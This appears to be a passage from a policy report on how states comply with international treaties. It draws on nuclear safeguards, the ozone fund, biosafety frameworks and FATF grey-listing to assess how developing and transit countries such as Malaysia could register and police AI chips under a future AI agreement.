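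A state tells the committee what it needs, and the committee, which runs no aid programmes of its own, passes the request to governments and organisations that have offered assistance. One of them may take it up. This suits a request for a short legal review but works less well for salaries, scanners or anything else that needs money for years, because nobody has a duty to respond. A poor state can therefore have a binding obligation without any assured means of meeting it.

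Biological weapons rules have similar gaps. A CBW Events paper on the Biological Weapons Convention attributes incomplete national laws to competition for parliamentary time, and weak enforcement to a lack of resources. It also notes that some of the rules overlap with those that Resolution 1540 requires. A ministry can therefore meet several obligations with one law on dangerous materials, if its officials notice the overlap in time.

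### Why states fail to comply

Two well-known articles give opposite explanations for records like these. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, because negotiating a treaty takes effort and governments seldom agree to one that goes against their interests. They usually attribute violations to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, and the time it takes to change laws and industries. They therefore recommend that treaty bodies clarify the rules, ask for reports, settle disputes and help governments that fall behind. They think sanctions are costly and rarely work.

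The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom reply in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is generally high, but argue that this is often because treaties require little. They call an agreement "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, so the larger the penalty has to be.

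Suppose a government could earn $20 million by letting a foreign customer train a forbidden model on its territory, and other states have a one-in-four chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $80 million to make cheating unprofitable on average, because a quarter of $80 million is $20 million. Training the government's officials would change neither the gain nor the chance of being caught. If the government could gain nothing by cheating, no penalty would be needed and help might be enough.

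The record supports both sides, depending on the kind of duty. Naming a national authority takes a government one letter, and 192 of 193 members have done it. This is the shallow compliance that Downs and his co-authors describe, and it doesn't prove that small states can carry out a demanding treaty.

The missing chemical weapons laws fit Chayes and Chayes's argument better. Papua New Guinea gains nothing by having no law against nerve gas, so too little fear of punishment doesn't explain why it hasn't passed one. The same goes for most of the 21 states with little nuclear material that sent no declarations. "Lack of capacity" is still a slightly misleading name for the problem, since free legal help is available and most of the drafts exist. These governments lack a reason to deal with this bill before other pending bills. Chayes and Chayes are right that penalties would be a clumsy answer,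 but more training would not help much either.

Iran, by contrast, has a large nuclear programme and experienced staff, so it does not lack the means to comply. In its June 2026 statement, the EU blamed Iran's "persistent lack of cooperation" for the IAEA's inability to verify its highly enriched uranium, much of which has been out of inspectors' reach since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A COMPASS mission would not solve this. In 2019, too, three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities. This kind of breach is rarer than a late report and much more dangerous.

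How much an AI risk agreement requires of a state probably depends on whether the state hosts large numbers of chips. A country with none would have to do little, and the likely failures are a stalled bill or an unanswered letter. A model law and a named official could fix many of these. A government that earns money from foreign-owned data centres would have to do much more. Small states' good compliance with nuclear and chemical weapons rules is poor evidence of how such a government would behave, because almost none of those states ever had anything to hide or sell.

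Rewards may work where courses and threats do not. The IAEA also gives its members access to nuclear technology and training. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) describes this as an exchange for meeting safeguards obligations and suggests studying whether AI could have an equivalent. The closest equivalent in the draft by Scher and colleagues is the members' right to buy AI chips. Treaties that pay poor states directly for the costs of compliance, such as the ozone agreement, are a better test of what money can achieve.

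### Which nuclear tools would work for AI

Krawec's paper takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and compares them with possible equivalents for AI models and computing hardware. She rates each equivalent by how technically difficult it would be, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three of the tools at length, and takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

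She rates an open-source database as the most feasible. The IAEA's own system searches twice a day for news reports, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear activities, and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries for their assigned countries, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. An AI version could track model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Independent researchers could run it without permission from any government or company, so an African research centre could do so with a modest grant. It would miss anything nobody had written about, probably including many small sites in countries with little technology journalism.

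Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA, monthly or quarterly, about uranium trade that their agreements do not cover. Krawec's AI version would have developers publish more about computing use, incidents and outside audits, as they already do to some extent when they release a model. This depends on the goodwill of companies, few of which are based in developing countries.

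An inventory of hardware gets a low rating. Data centre operators would list their chips, servers, memory and network equipment in confidential reports, much as a laboratory lists its uranium. Krawec objects that no international body has the power to demand such lists, but a single country could require them by law. Kenya, for example, could make its own data centres file the reports with a Kenyan office. Counting chips would be easier than accounting for uranium, because chips have serial numbers and don't need to be weighed.

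Nuclear accounting works because uranium that goes into a bomb is no longer in the laboratory, so a correct balance is good evidence that nobody took any. Counting chips would not reveal a forbidden training run, because training does not use them up.

Several nuclear tools would transfer in part, and some not at all:

| IAEA tool | What it reveals about nuclear material | What it could reveal about AI chips |
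|---|---|---|
| Inventory list | Whether any is missing | Whether any chips are missing, but not what they did |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone moved or opened something | Whether anyone moved chips or changed the cables between them |
| Commercial satellite images | New buildings and activity around a site | Large data centres, but not one rented hall |
| Measurements of radiation | Type and amount of material | Nothing |
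| Samples wiped from surfaces | Traces of past work, even undeclared work | Nothing |

AI inspection has no equivalent of surface sampling, which is a great loss. A few particles of enriched uranium on a wall can contradict a government's account of what happened in the building, and a network of laboratories in more than a dozen countries analyses such samples for the IAEA. Chips draw power and give off heat while they work, but they leave nothing that an inspector could collect afterwards. Once a training run is over, the evidence consists of the model itself, which fits on a portable disk, and records that the operator controls.

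Trade in nuclear material also differs from trade in AI chips. Governments license nearly every significant transfer of nuclear material, and the customer is usually a power company or research institute that the authorities know. AI chips are commercial goods that private firms buy, rent out and resell. The narrow supply chain described in the previous section makes up for some of this difference, but only for new chips.

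Seals and cameras look like the most useful nuclear safeguards for a small state to borrow for AI governance because they need few local staff. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua. In mid-2025 it had its own equipment in only 59 countries, so most states with safeguards agreements hosted none. Its Department of Safeguards now also works with companies to design new reactors that inspectors can easily monitor. Kenya could ask for the same at its planned Baringo data centre, where leaving room for sealed racks and inspectors' instruments would be much cheaper before construction than after.

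### A small quantities protocol for chips

Exempting states with few chips would spare dozens of governments from filing empty reports, but the reason the nuclear exemption is relatively safe does not apply to AI. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to obtain material for a weapon as up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more, and it checks the short routes most often. A country without reactors or enrichment plants would normally need years to build them, so a lapse in its reporting leaves time to react. By contrast, the 64 servers for the Nairobi site in the previous section would arrive on one lorry and could pass the draft treaty's first limit in 11 hours.

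A chip exemption would therefore have to avoid the mistake of 1974. Each state would still make a first declaration, backed by a search, and inspectors would keep the right to visit. The state would also have to give notice before the first large delivery, as the revised nuclear protocol requires when a government decides to build a facility. For a chip site, this notice would have to come with the purchase order or the building permit, since building the hall may be the only slow step. The exemption should end automatically when the chips arrive, not when the government writes a letter, because 13 states had still not written theirs on the nuclear protocol twenty years after the IAEA invited them to.

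## Ozone, biosafety and money-laundering rules: what assistance achieved

Many small states neglected their weapons laws because they had little to guard, but refrigerant gases, modified seeds and laundered money turn up almost everywhere. The international rules on them therefore require continuing technical work even from poor governments. Richer countries have helped to pay for ozone offices in developing countries since 1992. For biosafety, they mostly paid for plans that governments then had to carry out. The money-laundering rules rely much more on a public list of countries that fall short than on aid.

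### An ozone office in almost every developing country

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these chemicals in fridges, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the protocol. These gases replaced many of the earlier chemicals and do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Developing countries have a later timetable than rich ones, and most must cut their HFC use to 10 per cent below a baseline by 2029 and 30 per cent below by 2035.

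In a country that makes none of these gases, the yearly check is one subtraction:

imports − exports = consumption

A government with a limit of 45 tonnes and no exports issues import licences for at most 45 tonnes, and customs officers stop any shipment without a licence. Actual limits weight each gas by the damage it does, much as H100-equivalents weight chips by their computing power. Small countries usually have few importers, so one official can know them all.

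The Multilateral Fund, which richer countries finance, covers developing countries' extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol. Seven developing and seven richer countries sat on its Executive Committee in 2025, with Lesotho as vice-chair. By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion. About $210 million (5 per cent) went to national ozone offices, according to a report by the treaty's technical and economic advisers (TEAP, *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report*, 2026). That averages around $42,000 a year for each of 146 countries over 34 years.

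The Fund approved its first office grants in June 1992 and has renewed them every few years since. The minimum grant is now $60,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of what Kenya spends on its data protection office. Pakistan set up its ozone office inside the environment ministry in 1996. The office oversees compliance, and UNDP supports its work on enforcement and data (UNDP 2025). In 2025 the Fund approved emergency money for an office after a fire destroyed its building.

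The officials also get steady advice through UNEP's regional networks, in which ozone officers meet to compare rules, training and cases of illegal trade. TEAP regards the networks as very cost-effective. For 2027 to 2029, TEAP expects UNEP's advisory programme to need $39.4 million, nearly as much as the $44.9 million for the offices. The two together come to about $195,000 a year for each of 144 countries.

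Before a government receives another instalment of money for its phase-down plan, it must report on what it did with the last one. In 2025 the Executive Committee arranged for checks on small countries' HFC figures, at up to $30,000 per country, with the results due alongside the next funding request. Governments report their consumption to both the treaty's secretariat and the Fund, so comparing the two sets of figures can reveal mistakes. UN agencies were helping several governments explain differences between their two sets of figures for 2023, and the Fund wrote to six governments that had not sent their data.

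The Multilateral Fund (2025) reports that its projects had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals by May 2025, weighted by the harm they do, against 488,766 planned. African countries had eliminated 22,448 tonnes, about 3 per cent less than planned. Some governments were late in requesting their next instalment of funding, but the Executive Committee noted no indication that any of them had broken the treaty's limits.

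It is hard to say how much of this the offices achieved. Most of the Fund's money went to bigger users, many of them with factories to convert. Low-consuming countries received $350 million of about $4.06 billion, according to the totals in the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which made compliance cheaper everywhere. Almost every eligible country had an office, so there is no comparison group of similar countries without one.

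### What evaluators say about the ozone offices

Evaluators judge the offices favourably, but there is less independent evidence than one would expect after three decades. TEAP calls the grants "instrumental" in the phase-out and credits the offices with continuity and policy leadership, but its task was to advise governments on how much to put into the Fund next. UNEP's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) recommended considering the Fund as a model for other environmental treaties. It also recommended considering how to fund the offices in future, especially in small countries.

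The offices had reason to worry about this. The Executive Committee had agreed to renew their grants at existing levels only until the end of 2010. In a decision on UNEP's ozone website, the treaty's members urged it to keep paying because a limit could weaken countries' ability to comply. The support has lasted because governments kept renewing it, but they never made it permanent. By May 2025 the Executive Committee had got only as far as approving the terms of a study on whether its phase-out plans for one group of chemicals had led to lasting policies.

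TEAP also describes difficulties in small countries, where import quotas are the main tool. Labelling rules and product standards are harder to enforce there because equipment arrives from all over the world, and some of it is obsolete stock that nobody else wants. Bans on equipment can cause shortages and smuggling. The same offices therefore seem to be better at counting imports than at judging products.

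Small countries also pay proportionately more for the basic system. TEAP looked at what representative countries would spend on regulations, licensing, customs procedures and other work that costs much the same in any country. In four of the smaller ones, this work took 38 to 63 per cent of their first HFC grant. The percentages are rough because the sample had one country in each size group.

The ozone treaty has an outside check that most treaties lack, because the banned gases end up in the air. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found new emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that every country should have stopped producing by 2010. Subtracting exports from imports would not have revealed an undeclared factory. Governments responded with a decision on stronger enforcement, and the Fund is now considering pilot projects for more regional monitoring stations.

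### Biosafety: more than 130 drafts

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, covers living genetically modified organisms that cross borders, such as seeds. Before the first shipment of a modified seed for planting, the importing country can assess the risk and decide whether to accept the seed. This requires a law, an office that receives applications, scientists who can assess them, inspectors and some way to consult the public. Together these make up a national biosafety framework.

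The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds poorer countries' work under environmental treaties, paid for most of the early help. It endorsed the main drafting project in March 2001, before the protocol was in force, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Terminal Evaluation Review form* (2017). UNEP ran the project, which was planned for 100 countries, and 124 took part. Counting other projects, more than 130 countries worked on frameworks, and 142 received GEF support for biosafety.

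The GEF Independent Evaluation Office (2006) visited 11 countries and reviewed 38 completed frameworks. It concluded that the support had helped countries ratify the protocol quickly and had given them a legal and scientific foundation. It also found that the planners had allowed too little time and money, underestimated how complicated the work would be in each country, and involved interested groups unevenly.

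The number of frameworks that came into operation is much less certain. UNEP (2006) compares the 124 countries that drafted frameworks with eight that took part in demonstration projects to put them into practice, but eight is not the total that worked, since other countries had help later. Another UNEP project, from 2006 to 2014, aimed at "functional, workable and transparent" frameworks, which implies that the drafts alone had not been enough. In a 2022 decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the protocol's parent treaty, the protocol's members were still welcoming progress towards functional administrative arrangements.

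The design of the grants probably explains part of this. A drafting project ends when the draft is finished, so neither the consultant nor the ministry loses anything if the office never opens. UNESCO's AI readiness assessments have the same weakness and have also spread quickly to dozens of countries.

A government may sensibly leave its biosafety office unstaffed if no company applies to import modified seeds, because the office then has nothing to decide. Modified crops are also very controversial. GEF's evaluators praised its support for staying neutral on them, but neutral advice can't settle a domestic dispute over whether the country wants the crops. The governments in the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had all agreed on which chemicals to eliminate.

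### Money laundering: good laws and poor results

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets 40 recommendations for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. In April 2022 it had 39 members, 37 of them countries or territories, which accounted for about 85 per cent of the world economy. Most developing countries are not FATF members but belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations.

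A government has to make banks and some other businesses identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. A financial intelligence unit, which most countries now have, receives these reports and passes leads to investigators. Supervisors check that the businesses comply, and prosecutors have to take cases to court.

The FATF and its regional bodies then review each country. Experts from several other governments read its laws, visit, and publish a report with two sets of ratings:

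- 40 ratings for technical compliance, one per recommendation, on whether the necessary laws, rules and institutions exist.
- 11 ratings for effectiveness, on whether they achieve results, such as supervisors who catch weak controls or prosecutors who win cases.

Each rating has four levels, of which the top two count as satisfactory. FATF (2022) gives the average share of satisfactory ratings for the 120 countries reviewed by December 2021:

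| Countries | Laws and institutions | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The overall figure for laws was 36 per cent in 2012, so countries changed their rules quickly. The gap between having adequate laws and being effective can be even wider in individual subjects. About half the countries had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were effective at it. Only 10 per cent supervised businesses effectively.

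The low scores look like isomorphic mimicry, and the FATF has complained of a "tick box" approach to adopting laws. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment of money-laundering risks in the year before the reviewers arrived, and for over half it was their first. The timing looks like preparation for an inspection, but it also left officials little time to act on the findings, which would lower even a sincere government's effectiveness score.

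The table also somewhat overstates the gap, because the FATF updates the legal ratings when a country reports improvements, but its effectiveness figures come from the original reviews. A country that passed a law in 2018 and made it work by 2021 could get credit only for the law. Rich countries did badly too, with fewer than half of their effectiveness ratings satisfactory, so a lack of money and staff cannot be the whole reason. The task itself is hard because criminals adapt, much of the evidence is abroad, and nobody knows how much dirty money there is to find.

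### The grey list and what it costs

A bad review can put a country on the FATF's list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. The FATF may consider listing a country if, for instance, 20 or more of its legal ratings are unsatisfactory, or if six or more of its effectiveness ratings are at the lowest level. It gives priority to countries with larger financial systems, so a bad score does not always lead to listing. The listed government works through an action plan, and reviewers visit before it can leave the list. A separate black list covers the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

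Grey-listing by the FATF carries no fine, but it does harm because banks treat customers from listed countries as riskier. When the list changed on 30 October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A Congolese importer with a clean record could have faced more questions and delays because of her government's score.

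Two studies have measured the effect on money entering the country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large fall. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, compared flows just before and after the FATF's announcements and also used a statistical model to allow for other differences between countries. It found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, which is $130 million to $260 million a quarter for a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion.

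A loss of that size gets a finance minister's attention, and it is thousands of times the minimum yearly grant to an ozone office. But the penalty is crude, because some of the lost money was presumably ordinary investment that a poor country needed. The figures do not show how much was criminal.

The FATF's grey list does lead governments to reform. By April 2022 the FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 had made the required changes and left the process. In June 2026 Algeria and Namibia came off the list after completing their plans on time (FATF, 2026), while Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina went on (U.S. Treasury, 2026). In October the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Bulgaria and Monaco came off, while Vietnam stayed on with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, Reuters, 2026).

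If one of the world's poorest states can complete such a plan, a strong penalty can apparently produce reforms where capacity is low. But a country leaves the list by completing an agreed set of actions, which doesn't show that laundering money there has become difficult. The FATF reported in 2022 that money-laundering prosecutions were still rare in most countries.

### Four differences between the cases

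The three regimes differ in at least four ways that could explain their results:

| | Ozone | Biosafety | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting money for staff | Yes, grants since 1992 | Mostly projects that ended | Mostly national budgets |
| Narrow, countable task | Tonnes imported against a yearly limit | A separate scientific judgement on each organism | Laws are countable, results much less so |
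| Few firms to watch | A few importers in a small country | Few applicants in many countries | Banks, lawyers, accountants, estate agents and others |
| Penalty for failure | Instalments at risk | Little beyond official criticism | The grey list |
| Measured result | Planned phase-out slightly exceeded | Over 130 countries in drafting projects, far fewer shown to be working | Outside the FATF's own members, 73% satisfactory on laws and 14% on effectiveness |

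Ozone has all four features and the best result, which is suggestive, but three cases cannot show which feature mattered. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and the table covers only three. Other differences might also explain the results. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals became available, and developing countries had half the votes on the Fund's committee, whereas most of them are not members of the FATF. The results are also in different units, and a tonne of gas cannot be compared with a rating.

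Comparisons within a regime are slightly stronger evidence than comparisons between regimes, because more factors stay the same. Ozone offices with the same staff and funders manage quotas better than product standards. Large banks generally understand their money-laundering risks, while small lenders, lawyers and estate agents often do not. Both patterns suggest that regulation works better when tasks are narrow and involve few firms. The evidence for long-term salary funding is weaker because it rests mainly on the contrast between ozone and biosafety.

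### Would a duty to register AI chips resemble the ozone case?

A duty to register AI chips looks more like the ozone case than the biosafety or money-laundering cases, because an official would count objects with serial numbers and a small country would have few buyers to watch. An office of one or two people might be enough for a state with no large sites, and a grant similar in size to the ozone grants could pay for it. Even at the full $195,000 a year per country, which includes advice, supporting 144 countries would cost about $28 million a year. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides no such money for ordinary members.

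The comparison is weaker for the physical goods. Refrigerant leaks and wears out, so importers keep buying it, and a missed shipment distorts one year's figures. Chips work for years, so if customs officers miss the lorry with 64 servers for the hall outside Nairobi, the register stays wrong until someone visits the hall. Chips also can't be detected in the atmosphere, as refrigerant gases can. The nearest equivalent to atmospheric measurements would be chip makers' sales records, which an international body could compare with the national registers, as the Fund compares its two sets of consumption figures.

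The chips come from so few companies that withholding them could serve as a penalty. Nvidia and the large cloud providers could treat a listed country as banks treat a grey-listed one and refuse to supply it until inspectors had visited. That would hurt Kenya but not a country with no plans to buy chips, whose office would depend on the grant alone. It would also hurt a university that had registered every chip it owned.

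Registering chips is still cheaper than limiting what people do with them. Most of the Multilateral Fund's money paid for changing products and practices, and only a twentieth went to the offices that kept records. If a training limit stopped a Kenyan firm from building a Swahili model, following the ozone precedent would mean compensating the firm or offering it a substitute, perhaps computing time on an approved model. Rich countries paid in the ozone case because the benefit was global. The Fund estimates that developing countries' cuts in ozone-depleting substances avoided 51 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2021, at about seven US cents a tonne.

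### Would a duty to supervise AI models?

Supervising AI models has almost none of the features that helped the ozone offices. Safety has no agreed unit that officials can count, so they have to judge each model, as biosafety offices judge each seed. They also need skills for which companies pay far more than a $60,000 grant could cover. Most of the few developers are abroad, and the many firms that use their models are scattered, like the lawyers and estate agents whom money-laundering supervisors struggle to reach.

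A regulator can keep count of some parts of the duty, such as whether a developer registered a training run, filed its test results and reported incidents on time. These checks are worth doing, and a small office could manage them. But a developer can file every form and still have run poor tests, so the counts are more like the FATF's legal ratings than its effectiveness ratings.

Small states could instead let a shared team make the judgements and keep only the legal power to act on them, as Wiaterek and her co-authors in effect propose for Africa. The ozone networks suggest that regional cooperation lasts when each country also has its own official taking part. Paying 130 governments to draft laws on supervising AI models would be quick and popular, but the biosafety experience suggests that most of the drafts would then wait for a budget.

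A grey list for model supervision would carry a similar risk. If governments faced a heavy penalty before they had staff who could test a model, they would probably pass the laws just before the reviewers came, as many did for the FATF. Reviewers could partly prevent this by giving each office a model with a known fault and checking whether its staff found it.

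## How host and transit countries police AI chips now

A few developing countries already have to track AI chips, because the United States restricts where advanced chips may go and expects host countries to help. These rules are set by a supplier and aimed mainly at China, so they are only a rough test of a risk agreement. The practical work is similar, though, because officials have to find out which chips arrived, who has them and whether they left again. Malaysia has the fullest record. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

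### What the American rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China needs a BIS licence, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in a third country. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a much wider licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese firms' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have used the resulting confusion to buy chips without a licence. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that such sales had needed a licence all along, but told genuine data centre operators that they could continue their existing operations.

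Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them over the internet from data centres abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100, with rounded figures:

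1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The hall outside Nairobi with 512 H100s would therefore fall below the threshold even if one Chinese company rented all of it. Yet in 31 days, 750 H100s running at half speed would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips across connected sites.

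The rule also covers a later change of use. Suppose an operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, buys chips to serve local banks and a year later rents them to a Chinese AI company. It then needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to buyers the United States wants to exclude. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. A Malaysian company thus needs a licence for servers that an American cloud provider in Malaysia can import without one.

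The rule requires companies to check their customers and places no formal obligations on host governments. But BIS says it will look for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This resembles the FATF's grey list, including in how private lenders react. Three days before BIS released the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that banks had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. One banker told her that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

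### Malaysia's permit rule and its results

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 US-made AI chips have needed a permit to leave the country. The legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which implements Resolution 1540 in Malaysia. The Act covers goods that could help someone make weapons, and a catch-all provision covers goods not on its list, so the government could act within months without asking parliament for a new law. Exporters must give at least 30 days' notice, twice as long as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require.

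Malaysia's trade ministry leads enforcement through a committee set up under the Act. In November 2026 the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said the other agencies involved were the police, customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). He did not say how many people work on chips. Most recipient states would struggle to coordinate five such agencies, and Malaysia did so to enforce a law that originally had nothing to do with AI.

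The clearest result came in June 2026, when customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers with AI chips that were passing through its free zone without permits. *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (The Star, 2026) values them at nearly 53 million ringgit, or roughly $13 million. If each server held eight chips, the shipment contained 576, slightly more than the imagined delivery to Nairobi. That is about $180,000 a server, well below the $250,000 or so that eight H100s cost in 2025, so the chips may have been older or the shipping papers may have understated the price. Customs officers in a middle-income country had found a shipment of about the size that satellites would miss.

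The seizure of 576 chips is small compared with the likely traffic. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The seizure equals 0.4 per cent of their middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody sees most of the trade. The estimate covers all routes, so Malaysia's share is unknown, and it excludes rented computing power.

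The investigations have produced less. In April 2025, Malaysian police began investigating whether the country was serving as a transit hub or whether local companies were acting as fronts. Nineteen months later, the home minister called the investigation "very complex" and reported no findings.

Malaysia's trade ministry handled the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in a confused way. The United States suspects Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia hardware to China, and in November 2026 it blacklisted the company and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that nobody was investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry said that it had never cleared the company and that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix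 was a tenant had been routine monitoring. It said it was now checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country and, if so, whether they had left legally.

That check came sixteen months after the permit rule began. It would probably have been quick with a list of arrivals to compare with departures, but a country that doesn't license imports has no such list.

### What officials can see

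By the end of November 2026, Malaysian officials had much better information at the border than inside the data centres:

| What an official would want to know | What Malaysia had in place | Who would know anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI chips enter | Ordinary customs papers, no licence | Importer, server maker and chip maker |
| Which chips leave or pass through | A permit for US-made AI chips | Shipper |
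| Which companies rent space for chips | Visits by the trade ministry | Data centre operator |
| Who finally uses the chips | No duty to disclose | The tenant, and sometimes the operator |
| What the chips compute | No duty to disclose | The user |

On 1 December the trade minister told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and that he had asked Washington for a list of buyers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that the list would let officials follow shipments in a public registry. The list would fill the first row of the table and might help with the second.

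A list of chip buyers would do little to help officials find out who uses the chips and for what. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, a list of buyers would at best have led an official to Speedmatrix. She would have needed the contract between the two companies to trace the chips to Alibaba, and job records that no one was required to give her to learn what Alibaba computed.

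Electricity bills would not help much either. At the rate assumed for the Nairobi hall, the 750 H100s that trigger the American rule draw about one megawatt, less than a tenth of one per cent of the 1.4-gigawatt capacity of Malaysia's data centres. People in the industry estimate that about half of that capacity serves the Chinese market.

Nvidia probably knows more about some sites than the Malaysian government does. Teoh reports that the company makes its cloud partners supply some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. These partners are reporting on the customers who pay them, the same arrangement that made factory auditors in Gujarat unreliable.

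### Singapore and India

Singapore is a useful comparison because its police and customs service have a rich state's resources. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The law minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia. The case did not depend on American export law, because lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore.

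Even so, Singapore had difficulty with its wider inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies. In November 2026 the authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. Better training would not have solved this, because sales records, licence files and intelligence about the final buyer are mostly in the United States, and host countries have to rely on what is shared with them.

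In India, the records seem to have been good enough to identify shipments of AI servers. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had sent Russia about 1,100 Dell servers that spring and summer, of a model that can hold eight high-end Nvidia chips. Reporters found the shipments in trade data that gave the model, so Indian officials could presumably have found them too. But India's stated policy is to follow United Nations sanctions, not those of individual countries, so an American ban alone gave its customs officers no reason to stop the servers.

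### Capacity or willingness

In these cases, host countries may lack the means to track chips, which would make the trade minister's complaint a fair description of the problem. Or they may be able to track them but see no reason to enforce another country's rules, particularly against customers who bring in money.

The seizure at the airport supports the second reading, at least at the border. Once Malaysian law required an export permit, customs found a shipment without one. The missing import records also look more like a choice than an inability, because a government that can run a permit system for exports can run one for imports. Not collecting those records suited the boom in data centres, which rose from 0.4 per cent of approved investment in 2021 to 43.9 per cent in the first half of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts data centre and cloud investment at 123.5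 billion ringgit, about $30 billion, for the first nine months of 2026.

Malaysia's planned disclosure rules also seem intended to track only the chips covered by American controls. The Star's *Johari* (2026) reports that data centres will not have to declare other chips, so the rules would not give the government a full count of the AI computing power on its territory.

Pressure has changed Malaysia's behaviour. On 12 November the minister was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A week later he said that operators must comply with the American restrictions or stop operating in Malaysia (The Star, *Comply with US chip rules or quit, says Johari*, 2026). By 1 December the government had told all 117 approved data centre projects not to host the blacklisted companies or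 lease capacity to them. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said that he would accept no conditions that kept China or other countries from investing.

Capacity may still matter. No Malaysian official has had to establish what a cluster computed, so nobody knows whether the ministry could. The nineteen-month police investigation may be slow because of a lack of evidence, skill or enthusiasm, but the public record does not show which. The American rules have also been hard to follow. Malaysia asked Washington to explain what they meant for licences and for services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore are also far richer than most recipient states. A customs service in Sierra Leone might want to stop 72 servers but fail to recognise them.

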